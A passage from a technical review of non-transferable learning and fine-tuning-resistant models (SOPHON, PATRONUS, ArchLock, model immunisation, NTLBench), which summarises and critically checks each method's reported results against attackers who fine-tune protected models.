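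An owner with only source data also has trouble choosing settings. Wang and colleagues varied the loss weight $\alpha$ on VisDA, a dataset of twelve object categories that pairs synthetic images with real ones. Target accuracy ranged from 14.4% to 28.4% in the source-only version and from 8.7% to 11.3% in the target-specified version. Source accuracy barely changed in either version, so the owner could not have used it to tell a good value of $\alpha$ from a poor one.

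### Coverage on harder images

*Say No to Freeloader* compared three source-only methods on digits, which are small, simple images in only ten classes, and on two harder collections. Office-Home has 65 object categories in four domains (art, clip art, product pictures and real-world photographs), and DomainNet has 345 categories in six. The table gives averages over all pairs of domains, with the falls in percentage points.

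| Data | TA of reference model | Original NTL method: fall in TA / SA | CUTI-domain: fall in TA / SA | CUPI-domain: fall in TA / SA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four digit sets | 64.0% | 51.2 / 1.6 | 53.5 / 1.0 | 55.1 / 0.4 |
| Office-Home | 61.4% | 5.4 / 4.9 | 27.2 / 6.0 | 29.5 / 4.6 |
| DomainNet | 21.8% | 4.4 / 8.9 | 7.2 / 8.4 | 7.9 / 5.6 |

On Office-Home, the original method reduced accuracy almost as much for permitted users as for everyone else. On DomainNet, it reduced accuracy twice as much for permitted users as for others. The stand-ins for target data are probably the cause, because with real target data the same method lowered TA on Office-Home by 41.7 points. Office-Home has only about 60 images per category in each domain, which is very little for training a generator.

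CUPI-domain did better on average, but its results varied widely between pairs. On real-world photographs, its clip-art model's accuracy fell from 68.8% to 14.3%, while its art model's fell only from 72.2% to 62.8%. On DomainNet, the clip-art model's accuracy on sketches didn't change.

These results cast doubt on the claim that a source-only model fails on everything but its source. Every test domain is a standard benchmark dataset with the same classes as the source, and the barrier's strength depends heavily on which one is used. Some pairs are also weak tests. An ordinary MNIST model classifies only 33.3% of SVHN's house numbers correctly, so the barrier has little accuracy to remove. Low TA on four unseen domains is decent evidence that TA will be low on a similar fifth domain, but it provides little evidence about domains unlike those four.

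A test on chest X-rays shows a different problem. The model must decide whether a patient has tuberculosis, and the two domains are the ChinaSet and Montgomery collections. *Say No to Freeloader* reports that source-only CUPI-domain lowered TA by an average of 45.3 points, or 67%, with no loss of SA. This implies that TA fell from about 68% to about 22%, below the 50% that guessing would give. Because there are only two possible answers, a user who swapped every answer would be right about 78% of the time, which is better than the model with no barrier.

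A successful barrier can also block data that the owner wants to use. If a hospital replaces its X-ray machine, the model may treat the new images as a foreign domain, because source-only training can't distinguish a forbidden domain from a permitted one that the owner forgot to include. *Say No to Freeloader* acknowledges this loss of generality and leaves it to future work.

### Models that need a patch

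The authorisation scheme described earlier also uses these stand-ins for training. It produces a model that works only on source images carrying a faint pattern, or patch. In the digit experiment, Wang and colleagues tested each model on all five collections with and without the patch, which gives one authorised combination and nine unauthorised ones.

Accuracy on the authorised combination was between 88.9% and 98.9%, depending on the source. Average accuracy on the nine other combinations ranged from 9.1% to 19.2%. The highest accuracy on any unauthorised combination was 42.7%, for the MNIST-M model on patched MNIST images. Wang and colleagues consider this low enough to discourage users. The same model scored 9.5% on MNIST images without the patch, so most of its remaining accuracy on MNIST depended on the patch. It seems to have learned to detect the patch more thoroughly than it learned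 to reject other domains.

*Say No to Freeloader* repeated this design and also reversed it, so that clean source images were permitted and patched ones forbidden. There, the CUPI-domain model trained on clean STL-10 images scored 46.7% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 20.3% on patched ones. Again, the leak was larger for foreign images that matched the source in having or lacking a patch. In these experiments, accuracy on permitted data reaches 100% on CIFAR-10, whereas the source-only CUPI-domain model scored 86.2% in the ordinary test. The permitted-data accuracies therefore need some caution, because the test images may have overlapped with the training images.

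### Encoding the data for one model

All these methods change the model and rely on a guess about which data it will be given. *Catch-Only-One* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) instead leaves the model unchanged and encodes the data as "non-transferable examples", which only one chosen model can use. The other models are unknown, but the method doesn't need access to any of them.

A network's first layer usually multiplies the input by a matrix $W$, and the method depends on the fact that some changes to the input make little or no difference to the result. Suppose $W$ adds two pixels, with values 3 and 4, to give 7. Adding 5 to the first pixel and subtracting 5 from the second gives 8 and −1, which still add up to 7. In a different network that counts the second pixel twice, the same change would lower the result from 11 to 6.

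Real networks have many such directions. ResNet-50, a common image classifier, starts by turning patches of 147 numbers into 64 outputs, so there are at least 83 independent ways to change a patch without affecting them. To find the directions, Wang, Ma and colleagues use the singular value decomposition, which lists input directions along with how strongly $W$ amplifies each one. They keep those with an amplification of at most $\tau$ as the columns of a matrix $V$, draw a vector $z$ of random numbers, and release

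$$\tilde x = x+Vz,\qquad\text{where}\quad \|W\tilde x-Wx\|\le\tau\,\|z\|$$

The chosen model's first layer therefore produces nearly the same output as before. Another model has different weights and different insensitive directions, so the added noise usually disturbs it. Wang, Ma and colleagues also prove a lower bound on this disturbance, and the bound grows with the mismatch between the two models' insensitive directions. It applies to how much a network's output changes, not to its accuracy, so the evidence that other models fail comes from experiments.

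The experiments used five image classifiers on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. ResNet-50 scored 80.2% on images encoded for it, compared with 80.3% on clean images, while the other four networks classified at most 0.1% of the encoded images correctly. The results were weakest for SwinV2, whose own accuracy fell from 80.9% to 71.7%, while one of the other networks still classified 12.9% of the images encoded for SwinV2 correctly. The approach also worked on models that answer questions about pictures. On the MMBench benchmark, the authorised model, InternVL3, went from 72.7% to 72.6%, and the unauthorised Qwen2.5-VL fell from 78.8% to 18.3%.

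An attacker could try to retrain another model on the encoded images. Wang, Ma and colleagues simulated this by fine-tuning every weight of five networks on encoded CIFAR-10 images with correct labels. Accuracy ended between 10.3% and 11.2%, about the same as guessing among ten classes. One network had the same architecture as the authorised model, but its accuracy was only 10.7% after thirty passes through the data, compared with 96.2% for the authorised model.

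It is surprising that the attack failed so completely. The authorised model solves the task on these images with its ordinary weights, so suitable weights exist for that architecture, and the attacker had plenty of labelled examples for finding them. The training runs may have failed to converge. Accuracy on the attacker's own training images would help distinguish a strong encoding from a badly tuned attack.

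The protection also requires the authorised model to stay private, since anyone who has it can read the data. Even without the model, an attacker might work out which directions the noise occupies. Wang, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that such an attacker could filter out some of the noise and make the data partly useful again. They suggest that owners vary the directions with each release.

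## Training models to resist later fine-tuning

In *SOPHON*, Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024) started with a classifier trained on ImageNette, ten easily distinguished classes from ImageNet, and tried to stop anyone from adapting it to CIFAR-10. They compared an unprotected model, a model protected with the original NTL method, and a model trained with SOPHON. Before fine-tuning, all three had a TA of about 10%, the same as guessing. They then fine-tuned each model in three ways on labelled CIFAR-10 images, for 20 epochs (passes through the training data).

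| Model | SA at release | TA at release | TA after tuning all weights | TA after tuning only a new final layer | TA after tuning all weights with a new final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 99.6% | 9.3% | 84.8% | 44.5% | 85.1% |
| Original NTL method | 90.2% | 10.3% | 84.4% | 56.2% | 86.7% |
| SOPHON | 96.2% | 10.0% | 15.2% | 10.4% | 13.3% |

The unprotected model failed at first only because ImageNette and CIFAR-10 have different classes, and a few epochs of training fixed that. The NTL model's barrier disappeared just as quickly. With a new final layer, the NTL model did better than the unprotected one, perhaps because its training had included CIFAR-10 images and taught it features that distinguish them. The general NTL objective doesn't prevent fine-tuning from removing the barrier, because it covers only the owner's final weights.

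Deng and colleagues therefore proposed a different aim, which they call non-fine-tunable learning. Fine-tuning the protected model on the target domain should take an attacker at least as much effort as training a model from scratch. On CIFAR-10, training from scratch reached 62.7% accuracy after 20 epochs. If fine-tuning the protected model gives better results than training from scratch but worse results than fine-tuning the unprotected model, they count it as a partial success for the attacker.

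### Simulated attacks inside training

SOPHON keeps the two parts of the general NTL objective but measures the target loss after fine-tuning:

$$\min_\theta\;\Big\{\mu\,\mathbb{E}_{D_s}\big[L(f_\theta)\big]\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_t}\big[L(f_{\phi(\theta)})\big]\Big\}$$

Here $\phi$ is a fine-tuning procedure drawn from a set $\Phi$ of plausible ones, $\phi(\theta)$ denotes the weights it produces from $\theta$, and $\mu$ sets the importance of the source task. No formula gives $\phi(\theta)$, since fine-tuning is a long series of small steps, so SOPHON approximates it by running short fine-tuning attacks during training. The idea comes from model-agnostic meta-learning, which searches for starting weights from which a few training steps lead to good performance on a new task. SOPHON instead searches for starting weights from which those steps fail to produce good performance.

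Each round of training has five steps:

1. Copy the current weights and choose settings for a simulated attack. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, ranges from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-2}$, and the number of images per step ranges from 50 to 250. The attack either keeps the final layer or replaces it with a random one.
2. Fine-tune the copy on target images for 50 steps, using Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each weight.
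3. After every step, measure the copy's performance on other target images.
4. Combine these measurements into one loss and use it to update the original weights, then discard the copy.
5. Train the original weights on a batch of source images in the ordinary way.

The combined loss is

$$L_{\text{FTS}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\gamma_{i,k}\,L_\alpha\big(f_i^{\,k}\big)$$

where $f_i^{\,k}$ is the copy after $k$ steps of simulated attack $i$, $\gamma_{i,k}$ is a weight, and $L_\alpha$ is a loss that is low when the copy does badly. Summing over all the steps makes sense because a real attacker can stop at any point.

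Updating the original weights exactly would require tracking how a small change to them affects all 50 steps that follow, which takes second derivatives and a lot of memory. Deng and colleagues instead compute the slope of the loss at the copy's weights and apply it to the original weights, as though a change to the original weights would change the copy's weights by the same amount. For example, if a weight starts at 2.0, the simulated attack moves it to 1.5, and the slope there is 0.4, then an update with a learning rate of 0.1 changes the original weight from 2.0 to 1.96. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that this approximation may make the algorithm less accurate.

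### Losses that settle

Raising the ordinary classification error on target images causes the instability described earlier, in which the gradient is strongest on images the network already gets wrong. When Deng and colleagues tried this with cross-entropy, some runs ended in invalid numbers and others diverged after sudden jumps. They replaced cross-entropy with two losses that training can minimise.

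Inverse cross-entropy is $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of the correct class. It is 2.30 at $p=0.9$ and 0.01 at $p=0.01$. Its gradient with respect to the correct class's score is $p$, so the gradient shrinks as the network gets worse at predicting that class.

The other loss measures the divergence of the output from a uniform distribution over $C$ classes:

$$L_{\text{KLU}}=-\frac1C\sum_{j=1}^{C}\log\big(C\,p_j\big)$$

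With three classes and probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, the uniform loss is 0.32. It reaches zero when every class has a probability of one third. This loss needs no target labels, but it is less selective than inverse cross-entropy. Deng and colleagues give the example of an owner who wants to prevent racial profiling from photographs of faces. Inverse cross-entropy uses the race labels and could leave other tasks, such as identifying gender, intact, while the uniform loss suppresses every classification task on those faces. They used the two losses in more than 200 runs and saw no instability.

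SOPHON also covers diffusion models, which generate images by starting from noise and removing it step by step. The network predicts the noise in an image, and training normally reduces the squared error of that prediction. For the target domain, SOPHON instead minimises the square of the output itself, which drives the predicted noise towards zero. The slope of this loss also shrinks as the output approaches zero.

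Inverse cross-entropy can produce a model that has low accuracy but still uses information about the correct class, which could help an attacker. When Deng and colleagues fine-tuned a protected model with a very low learning rate, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 ended at about 1%. Accuracy so far below chance means that the model still uses this information, as with DSO's fixed wrong labels.

### SOPHON under shorter and longer attacks

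Deng and colleagues tested SOPHON on seven target datasets and six architectures, with three ways of fine-tuning and five optimisers. On the five classification datasets, the protected models scored between 8.8% and 19.6% after 20 epochs of fine-tuning, compared with 46.3% to 98.4% for models trained from scratch. The 19.6% score was on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, and was the same in all five runs, so the network was probably labelling every image as the same common digit. The five classifier architectures scored between 11.9% and 18.0% on CIFAR-10 after fine-tuning.

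The sixth architecture was a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, with celebrity faces as the target domain. The protected model's error on faces was 0.990 at release, close to the error of about 1 from always predicting zero noise. After 20 epochs of fine-tuning it was 0.705, while a model trained from scratch had reached 0.479. The protected model's error was still falling, however, from 0.750 five epochs earlier.

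Most of these tests used Momentum, an optimiser with one step size for all weights, and SOPHON resisted fine-tuning best with optimisers of that kind. On CIFAR-10, accuracy after 20 epochs was 10.6% with Momentum and 10.4% with Nesterov, a variant of it. With optimisers that adapt the step size to each weight, accuracy was higher, at 22.2% for Adagrad, 56.4% for Adadelta and 50.2% for Adam.

Because those three figures were still rising, Deng and colleagues trained for another 30 epochs. Accuracy reached 78.8% with Adadelta and 75.6% with Adam. By their account, a persistent attacker can gain 10.1 to 13.4 points over training from scratch, but needs 40 to 50 epochs instead of three or four. Adagrad averaged 49.8% with a standard deviation of 32 points, so some runs must have escaped the barrier while others stayed near chance accuracy. An attacker can therefore repeat the run and keep the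 best model.

These results support the abstract's claim that fine-tuning a protected model takes at least as much training as starting from scratch, but only for the first 20 epochs. An attacker who fine-tunes for 50 epochs ends up with a better model than training from scratch would give, which is a partial success by Deng and colleagues' definition. Having to train for 50 epochs on a dataset as small as CIFAR-10 would do little to deter an attacker.

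### Choosing an architecture that transfers badly

Fine-tuning changes a network's weights but usually keeps its architecture, meaning the layers and the connections between them. Zhou, Ren and Xu (2024), in *ArchLock*, put the barrier there. They look for an architecture $a$ that minimises

$$L_S\big(f_a(W^*)\big)\;-\;\beta\sum_i L_{T_i}\big(f_a(W^*_{T_i})\big)$$

where $W^*$ is the best set of weights for the source task and $W^*_{T_i}$ is the best set for target task $T_i$. A high score therefore requires the architecture to do badly on the target task even after someone has trained it there as well as possible.

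Because training every candidate architecture on every task would take too long, Zhou and colleagues train a small predictor that judges which of two architectures would do better on a task, given a numerical description of that task. Its training labels come from a majority vote of seven quick measurements on untrained networks. An evolutionary search then repeatedly alters a promising architecture and keeps the variants that rank high on the source task and low on the target task. When the owner doesn't know the target task, the search uses ten artificial task descriptions that resemble the source.

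The paper reports that ArchLock reduces transferability by up to 30% on one benchmark and 50% on another, measured by an architecture's average rank among all the candidates, not by its accuracy. On the first benchmark, with CIFAR-100 as the source and a known target, the average rank on target tasks fell from the 99.9th percentile to the 68.7th. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 91.2% to 89.1%, about the same loss as on the source task (73.3% to 71.2%). On ImageNet-16-120, a set of very small ImageNet pictures, accuracy fell from 46.5% to 37.3%.

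An attacker who gets 89.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 has little reason to care about the model's rank. The accuracy figures also came from benchmark tables for networks trained on each dataset, so the experiments did not test whether source weights help an attacker. Being limited to one architecture matters only to someone who wants those weights, because anyone training from scratch can choose a better architecture.

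### Removing the features an attacker would use

Ding, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Non-transferable Pruning*, share the concern behind the original NTL method's feature term, that fine-tuning can easily repair a network which only misnames the target classes. If the features mix those classes together, the attacker has much less to work with. Their method, NTP, adds a term to the usual loss to bring this about:

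$$R=\gamma\,\frac{\sum_c\|\bar z_c-\bar z\|}{\sum_c\sum_{i\in c}\|z_i-\bar z_c\|}$$

Here $z_i$ is the feature vector of target image $i$, $\bar z_c$ is the average for class $c$, $\bar z$ is the average of those class averages, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the term. The ratio comes from Fisher discriminant analysis and is high when the classes lie far apart and each forms a tight cluster.

If images have a single feature, with values 1 and 3 in one class and 7 and 9 in the other, the class averages are 2 and 8. Each class average is 3 away from the overall average of 5, and each image is 1 away from its class average, so the ratio is $6/4$, or 1.5. If the values are instead 1 and 9 in one class and 2 and 8 in the other, both class averages are 5 and the ratio is zero.

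NTP lowers this term while pruning the network. It alternates between adjusting the weights to reduce the loss and shrinking a second copy of them so that small values become zero, with a penalty that keeps the two sets close. It repeats these steps until the network is as sparse as the owner wants. Ding and colleagues set the default sparsity limit at 99% of the weights.

In one test, Ding and colleagues protected digit classifiers trained on MNIST and then fine-tuned all their weights on a tenth of the USPS data. The attacker's best accuracy across three learning rates was 79% against the original NTL method, 96% against CUTI-domain and 32% against NTP. They also propose a metric that compares fine-tuning with training from scratch for different amounts of data. By that metric, NTP failed between SVHN and SYN-D, two similar sets of coloured digits, because fine-tuning the pruned model still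 beat training from scratch.

*Probe-Me-Not* (2024) addresses a weaker attacker, who freezes the feature extractor and trains only a new classifier on top. Its method, EncoderLock, reduced accuracy on digit targets by up to 78.7% in relative terms with one architecture, while source accuracy fell by at most 3.53%. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, this kind of attack reached only 44.5% accuracy on the unprotected model, compared with 84.8% for tuning all the weights. Resistance to it is therefore weak evidence of resistance to full fine-tuning.

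### Text-to-image models

In a text-to-image model, a text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, a diffusion network uses them to produce compressed image features, and a decoder turns those features into a picture. Developers often add a filter that blocks unsafe prompts or images, but anyone with the code and weights can delete it. *PATRONUS* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) instead builds the filter into the decoder. It trains the decoder to turn the features of sexually explicit images into an almost black picture and to decode other features normally.

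They then protect both the decoder and the diffusion network with simulated attacks like those in SOPHON. Each attack fine-tunes a copy on unsafe images for 20 steps, with a randomly chosen optimiser, learning rate and batch size. The outer loss pushes the fine-tuned copy towards empty output, and an algorithm adjusts the balance between this loss and performance on ordinary images during training.

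Li and colleagues took versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, protected by PATRONUS or by one of two existing safety methods, ESD and SafeGen, and fine-tuned their diffusion networks on 200 unsafe images with captions. They measured the results by CLIP score, which rises when a picture matches its prompt. Black pictures score about 15 on their unsafe prompts. The score for PATRONUS stayed at about 17.5, while the scores for ESD and SafeGen rose to 32.5 after one step and 34.2 within ten. On ordinary prompts, PATRONUS scored 23.6 on a standard measure of distance from real images, compared with 23.4 for the unprotected model, so the protection reduced image quality only slightly.

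Li and colleagues also tested when the protection fails. It withstood up to 2,000 training images and 500 steps, after which the model occasionally produced unsafe pictures. They report that this is ten times the data and 25 times the computation that earlier defences withstood. Reporting a limit makes the result more useful than a claim of general resistance, though a determined attacker could easily run more than 500 steps.

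Some of the other tests stopped too early. In an attack on the decoder alone, 50 steps of Adam lowered the error on unsafe images from 0.409 to 0.019. The original decoder's error is about 0.003, and Li and colleagues conclude that 0.019 is too high for usable pictures. But the error had fallen from 0.032 to 0.019 in the last ten steps, so the test did not show where it would settle.

### Making fine-tuning slow

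Model immunisation is another name for training a model so that it is hard to fine-tune for harmful purposes but still usable for harmless ones. In *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025) gave the idea a mathematical basis for linear models and also tested their algorithm on deep networks. Their approach uses the Hessian matrix, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction around the current weights. The matrix's condition number $\kappa$ is the largest curvature divided by the smallest.

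A high condition number means that the loss resembles a long, narrow valley. Training has to take small steps to avoid overshooting the steep sides, and these small steps make slow progress along the nearly flat floor. For a loss shaped like a single bowl, a classical result for gradient descent with a fixed step size is

$$\|\theta_t-\theta^*\|^2\;\le\;\Big(1-\frac1\kappa\Big)^{t}\,\|\theta_0-\theta^*\|^2$$

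where $\theta^*$ is the best set of weights and $t$ is the number of steps. With $\kappa=10$, almost nothing of the original squared distance can remain after 100 steps. With $\kappa=1000$, up to 90% of it may remain. Immunisation therefore tries to raise $\kappa$ for the harmful task.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) object in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* that this inequality is only an upper limit on the distance, so training may go much faster than it suggests. For example, the loss $\tfrac12(1000x^2+y^2)$ has a condition number of 1000, but an attacker who starts at any point along the steep direction, where $y=0$, reaches the minimum in a single step with a learning rate of 0.001.

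Nguyen and colleagues derive a lower limit on the remaining loss. For all but the smallest learning rates, it is

$$L(\theta_{t+1})-L^*\;\ge\;\Big(1-\frac1\kappa\Big)^{3(t+1)}\big(L(\theta_0)-L^*\big)\;-\;c\sum_{i=1}^{t}\Big(1-\frac1\kappa\Big)^{3(t-i)}\|\nabla L(\theta_i)\|^2$$

where $L^*$ is the lowest possible loss, $\nabla L(\theta_i)$ is the slope at step $i$, and $c$ depends on the learning rate and the curvature. A high $\kappa$ keeps the positive term large, but steep slopes along the way can cancel it. The harmful loss therefore has to be flat as well as badly conditioned. In a bowl, a flat spot usually means that the bottom is near. Another of their inequalities, $\tfrac12\|\nabla L\|^2\ge\sigma_{\min}(L-L^*)$, allows a small slope far above the bottom only if the smallest curvature $\sigma_{\min}$ is tiny.

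Their method, BECON, is meant for large language models, whose Hessians are too big to compute. To flatten the loss, it takes one small step in the direction that most reduces the harmful loss, and penalises the resulting drop. To raise the condition number, it divides a batch of harmful examples into groups and computes the slope for each. The largest squared slope gives a rough lower limit on the largest curvature, and the smallest gives an upper limit on the smallest curvature, so training increases the largest squared slope and decreases the smallest. Flattening the loss makes the overall slope smaller, while raising the condition number makes one group's slope bigger, and both can happen if the groups' slopes largely cancel out.

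The theory also assumes a bowl-shaped loss and plain gradient descent, but deep networks have more complicated losses and attackers can use Adam. Optimisers that adapt the step size to each weight can partly compensate for uneven curvature, and such optimisers eventually broke SOPHON. The lower limit also depends on slopes along the whole path of the attack, while BECON flattens the loss only close to the released weights.

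*Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) instead makes each step of fine-tuning slower and more memory-intensive. It replaces some of a model's layers with much deeper stacks of small layers, trained to reproduce the originals' behaviour. Ordinary users need only a forward pass through the stacks, though this is still somewhat slower than with the original layers. Fine-tuning also requires a backward pass, which the added depth slows disproportionately, and the memory needed for intermediate results grows with depth. An attacker might reverse the process by training ordinary layers to imitate the deep stacks, so the strength of the lock depends on how difficult that would be.

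### Limits of the simulated attacks

How well SOPHON and PATRONUS work depends on how closely their simulated attacks resemble the real one. SOPHON probably failed against Adam because of the length of the attack, since its simulations also used Adam. The simulations lasted 50 steps. In the real attack, accuracy was still 10.0% after 2,500 steps (ten epochs) and had risen to 23.2% after 3,750 (fifteen epochs). PATRONUS simulated 20 steps and began to fail after about 500. Both defences lasted many times longer than their simulations, but an attacker could outlast them.

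The real attack on SOPHON may also have resembled the simulated ones too closely. Deng and colleagues write that they gave the defender and the attacker separate halves of the target training data, but 250 steps of 200 images add up to all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. If the attacker used the whole set, the simulated attacks had used some of the same images.

Longer simulations would probably help, but the current ones already take a lot of computation. With the default settings, SOPHON runs 800 rounds of three simulated attacks with 50 steps each, or 120,000 steps, on three high-end graphics processors. The 50-epoch attack that reached 75.6% took 12,500 steps. PATRONUS runs about 60,000 simulated steps for its two components to withstand 500 steps of attack. The owner does this training once and every attacker has to repair the model separately, but with open weights a single successful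 attacker can publish the repaired model for everyone else. Developers of tamper-resistant language models, who also train against simulated fine-tuning, face the same problem at a larger scale.

ArchLock and NTP avoid simulated fine-tuning but still need information about the target. When the target tasks for ArchLock's CIFAR-100 model were known, their average rank fell to the 68.7th percentile, but when they had to be guessed, it fell only to the 87.8th. NTP needs labelled target images to compute its Fisher term.

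These methods also reduce accuracy on the permitted task. SOPHON lowered SA by 3.4 to 4.2 points across the five classifiers. The loss barely changed between a network of 9.6 million parameters and one of 53.9 million, although Deng and colleagues suggest that larger models can better combine resistance to fine-tuning with accuracy on the permitted task. NTP lowered SA from 83.3% to 81.7% on ImageNette and from 64.8% to 58.6% on ImageWoof, a set of ten dog breeds. SOPHON's experiments do not measure how well a legitimate user can still fine-tune the model for a task of their own, which is often why people download a pre-trained model.

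## NTLBench: datasets, protocol and results before any attack

Most results so far come from the papers that introduced each method, and those papers used different networks, datasets and baselines. Hong and colleagues built NTLBench, a software framework for training and attacking several NTL methods under the same conditions. The framework supports more than 40,000 experimental configurations, but their paper reports results for only a small fraction of them.

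### Nine datasets and 116 domain pairs

NTLBench works with nine datasets, each of which shows the same classes in two to six domains.

| Dataset | Domains | What differs between domains | Ordered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 5: MNIST, USPS, SVHN, MNIST-M, SYN-D | Handwriting or print, colour, background | 20 |
| RotatedMNIST | 3 sets of rotated MNIST digits | Angle of rotation | 6 |
| CIFAR & STL | 2: CIFAR-10, STL-10 | Resolution and origin of the photographs | 2 |
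| VisDA | 2: synthetic and real images | Computer rendering or real picture | 2 |
| Office-Home | 4: art, clip art, product pictures, real-world photographs | Visual style and setting | 12 |
| DomainNet | 6: clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photographs, sketches | Visual style | 30 |
| VLCS | 4 older photograph collections | How each collection was put together | 12 |
| PACS | 4: photographs, art paintings, cartoons, sketches | Visual style | 12 |
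| TerraInc | 5 sets of wildlife pictures from automatic cameras | Camera location | 20 |

The order within a pair matters, because an owner who permits photographs and forbids sketches needs a different barrier from one who permits sketches and forbids photographs. A dataset with $n$ domains therefore gives $n(n-1)$ pairs, and the total is

$$20+6+2+2+12+30+12+12+20=116$$

Hong and colleagues write "more than 116", but their domain counts give exactly 116.

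Hong and colleagues also write that the domains within each dataset share the same labels. The frogs in CIFAR-10 and the monkeys in STL-10 are an exception, and they do not mention dropping either class. If they gave frogs and monkeys the same label, an ordinary CIFAR-10 model would get most monkeys wrong even without any barrier, so its TA could hardly exceed 90%.

### Methods, networks and attacks

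The five methods in NTLBench are the original NTL method, CUTI-domain, H-NTL, SOPHON and CUPI-domain. Hong and colleagues say these are all the NTL methods with open-source code, and they add the supervised reference model for comparison. SOPHON is the only one of the five designed to resist fine-tuning on forbidden data. NTLBench doesn't include ArchLock and NTP, which are also designed to resist it.

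The framework supports five families of image networks. VGG, ResNet and WideResNet are convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. ViT and Swin Transformer cut the image into patches and learn how the patches relate to each other.

The 15 attacks fall into three groups according to the data the attacker holds:

- **Source data (five attacks).** Four are ordinary fine-tuning. They combine two choices, whether to keep the final layer or replace it with a random one, and whether to train all the weights or only that layer. The fifth is TransNTL, the attack designed to break NTL barriers.
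- **Labelled target data (four attacks).** These are the same four kinds of fine-tuning, applied to the forbidden data.
- **Unlabelled target data (six attacks).** These are the SFDA methods SHOT, CoWA, NRC, PLUE, AdaContrast and DIFO.

Combining 116 pairs, five methods, five networks and 15 attacks gives 43,500 possible experiments, which is probably where the figure of 40,000 comes from.

### How the experiments ran

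Hong and colleagues randomly split each domain into 80% training, 10% validation and 10% test images, and resized every image to 64 by 64 pixels. They used the network from the original NTL paper, VGG-13 without batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network to steady its training. They trained each model for up to 50 epochs, using the batch size, learning rate and optimiser from each method's own code.

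For the remaining settings, they tried five values around the original one and kept the value with the best overall performance (OA) on the validation images:

$$\mathrm{OA}=\frac{\mathrm{SA}+(100-\mathrm{TA})}{2}$$

OA is a crude score, since a very low TA can make up for a poor SA. An unprotected model with an SA of 88.2% and a TA of 65.7% has an OA of 61.3. If a perfect barrier reduced TA to chance, which is 10% in a ten-class task, and left SA unchanged, OA would rise to about 89.

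Attackers received 10% of the training set and could train for up to 50 epochs. According to Deng and colleagues, CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images in all and STL-10 has 13,000 labelled ones. If NTLBench's split covered all these images, an attacker would have 4,800 from CIFAR-10 or 1,040 from STL-10.

Hong and colleagues paired each domain with the next one in its dataset's list and averaged the results. This gives 26 of the 116 pairs, or 35 if they also paired the last domain with the first. Research on domain adaptation often covers more of a dataset's pairs. For example, *COSMO* (2026), which adapts trained models to unlabelled data from a new domain, covers all 12 ordered pairs in Office-Home and weights them equally in the average.

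With neighbouring pairs, the result depends on the order of the list, which the paper doesn't give. DomainNet's domains are often listed alphabetically, as in *Unified Optimization of Source Weights and Transfer Quantities in Multi-Source Transfer Learning* (2026). In that order, two of the five neighbouring pairs would involve quick drawings, rough doodles that look very unlike paintings or photographs. That might explain why the reference model's TA on DomainNet is only 9.9% in NTLBench, against an average of 21.8% over all pairs in *Say No to Freeloader*.

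The paper's description of its protocol also omits two details needed to repeat the work: whether VGG-13 started from random weights or from weights already trained on ImageNet, and whether the search over five values covered one setting per method or several. NTLBench is released on GitHub, according to the accepted version, and the code should show both.

### What the paper reports

All the published attack results use VGG-13 on CIFAR & STL. Five methods and 15 attacks give 75 results, out of 43,500 possible experiments. The paper has no results at all for the other four network families. Its evidence that attacks break the barriers therefore covers many attacks and methods, but only one dataset pair and one network.

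Hong and colleagues also report no repeated runs or error bars. Deng and colleagues ran each SOPHON experiment five times with different random seeds and gave standard deviations, which varied a good deal. For example, when they fine-tuned all the weights of an unprotected model with a new final layer, the standard deviation was 6.7 points after one epoch and 0.4 after ten.

NTLBench reports CUPI-domain's SA on CIFAR & STL before any attack as 86.0% in three tables but 85.5% in the table of SFDA attacks. The changes listed in that table are measured from 85.5%, so the lower figure is probably from a separate training run rather than a misprint. The difference is therefore a small indication of how much the benchmark's results vary between runs. Half a point is too little to affect the conclusions about large failures, but it is as large as some of the gaps between methods.

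Small test sets add further uncertainty. *Unified Optimization* lists 2,427 images in Office-Home's art domain, so a test set of one tenth would have about 243. At an accuracy of around 66%, the standard error would be about three percentage points.

### Scores before any attack

The table shows SA followed by TA, both in per cent, for the reference model and the five methods. The last row gives the OA calculated from the averages.

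| Dataset | Reference | Original NTL method | CUTI-domain | CUPI-domain | H-NTL | SOPHON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 97.7 / 56.0 | 95.6 / 12.2 | 97.0 / 9.5 | 96.7 / 8.8 | 97.5 / 9.6 | 95.2 / 9.9 |
| RotatedMNIST | 99.2 / 62.4 | 98.7 / 12.3 | 99.2 / 15.5 | 98.8 / 21.0 | 99.0 / 10.8 | 96.6 / 38.8 |
| CIFAR & STL | 88.2 / 65.7 | 83.9 / 9.9 | 85.1 / 10.7 | 86.0 / 11.3 | 87.2 / 9.9 | 69.5 / 24.8 |
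| VisDA | 86.8 / 37.7 | 82.0 / 10.9 | 85.3 / 8.9 | 84.6 / 8.2 | 86.5 / 8.6 | 77.3 / 10.9 |
| Office-Home | 66.4 / 36.9 | 64.8 / 32.4 | 56.7 / 17.8 | 11.6 / 2.3 | 51.1 / 17.0 | 45.9 / 17.6 |
| DomainNet | 45.6 / 9.9 | 7.6 / 1.4 | 14.0 / 2.0 | 0.8 / 0.3 | 33.3 / 2.1 | 30.1 / 2.5 |
| VLCS | 79.9 / 56.9 | 78.0 / 27.1 | 78.3 / 26.7 | 77.5 / 29.5 | 79.2 / 42.7 | 79.4 / 29.5 |
| PACS | 89.5 / 47.3 | 85.8 / 18.0 | 88.4 / 18.3 | 87.8 / 11.5 | 89.1 / 22.1 | 86.7 / 21.6 |
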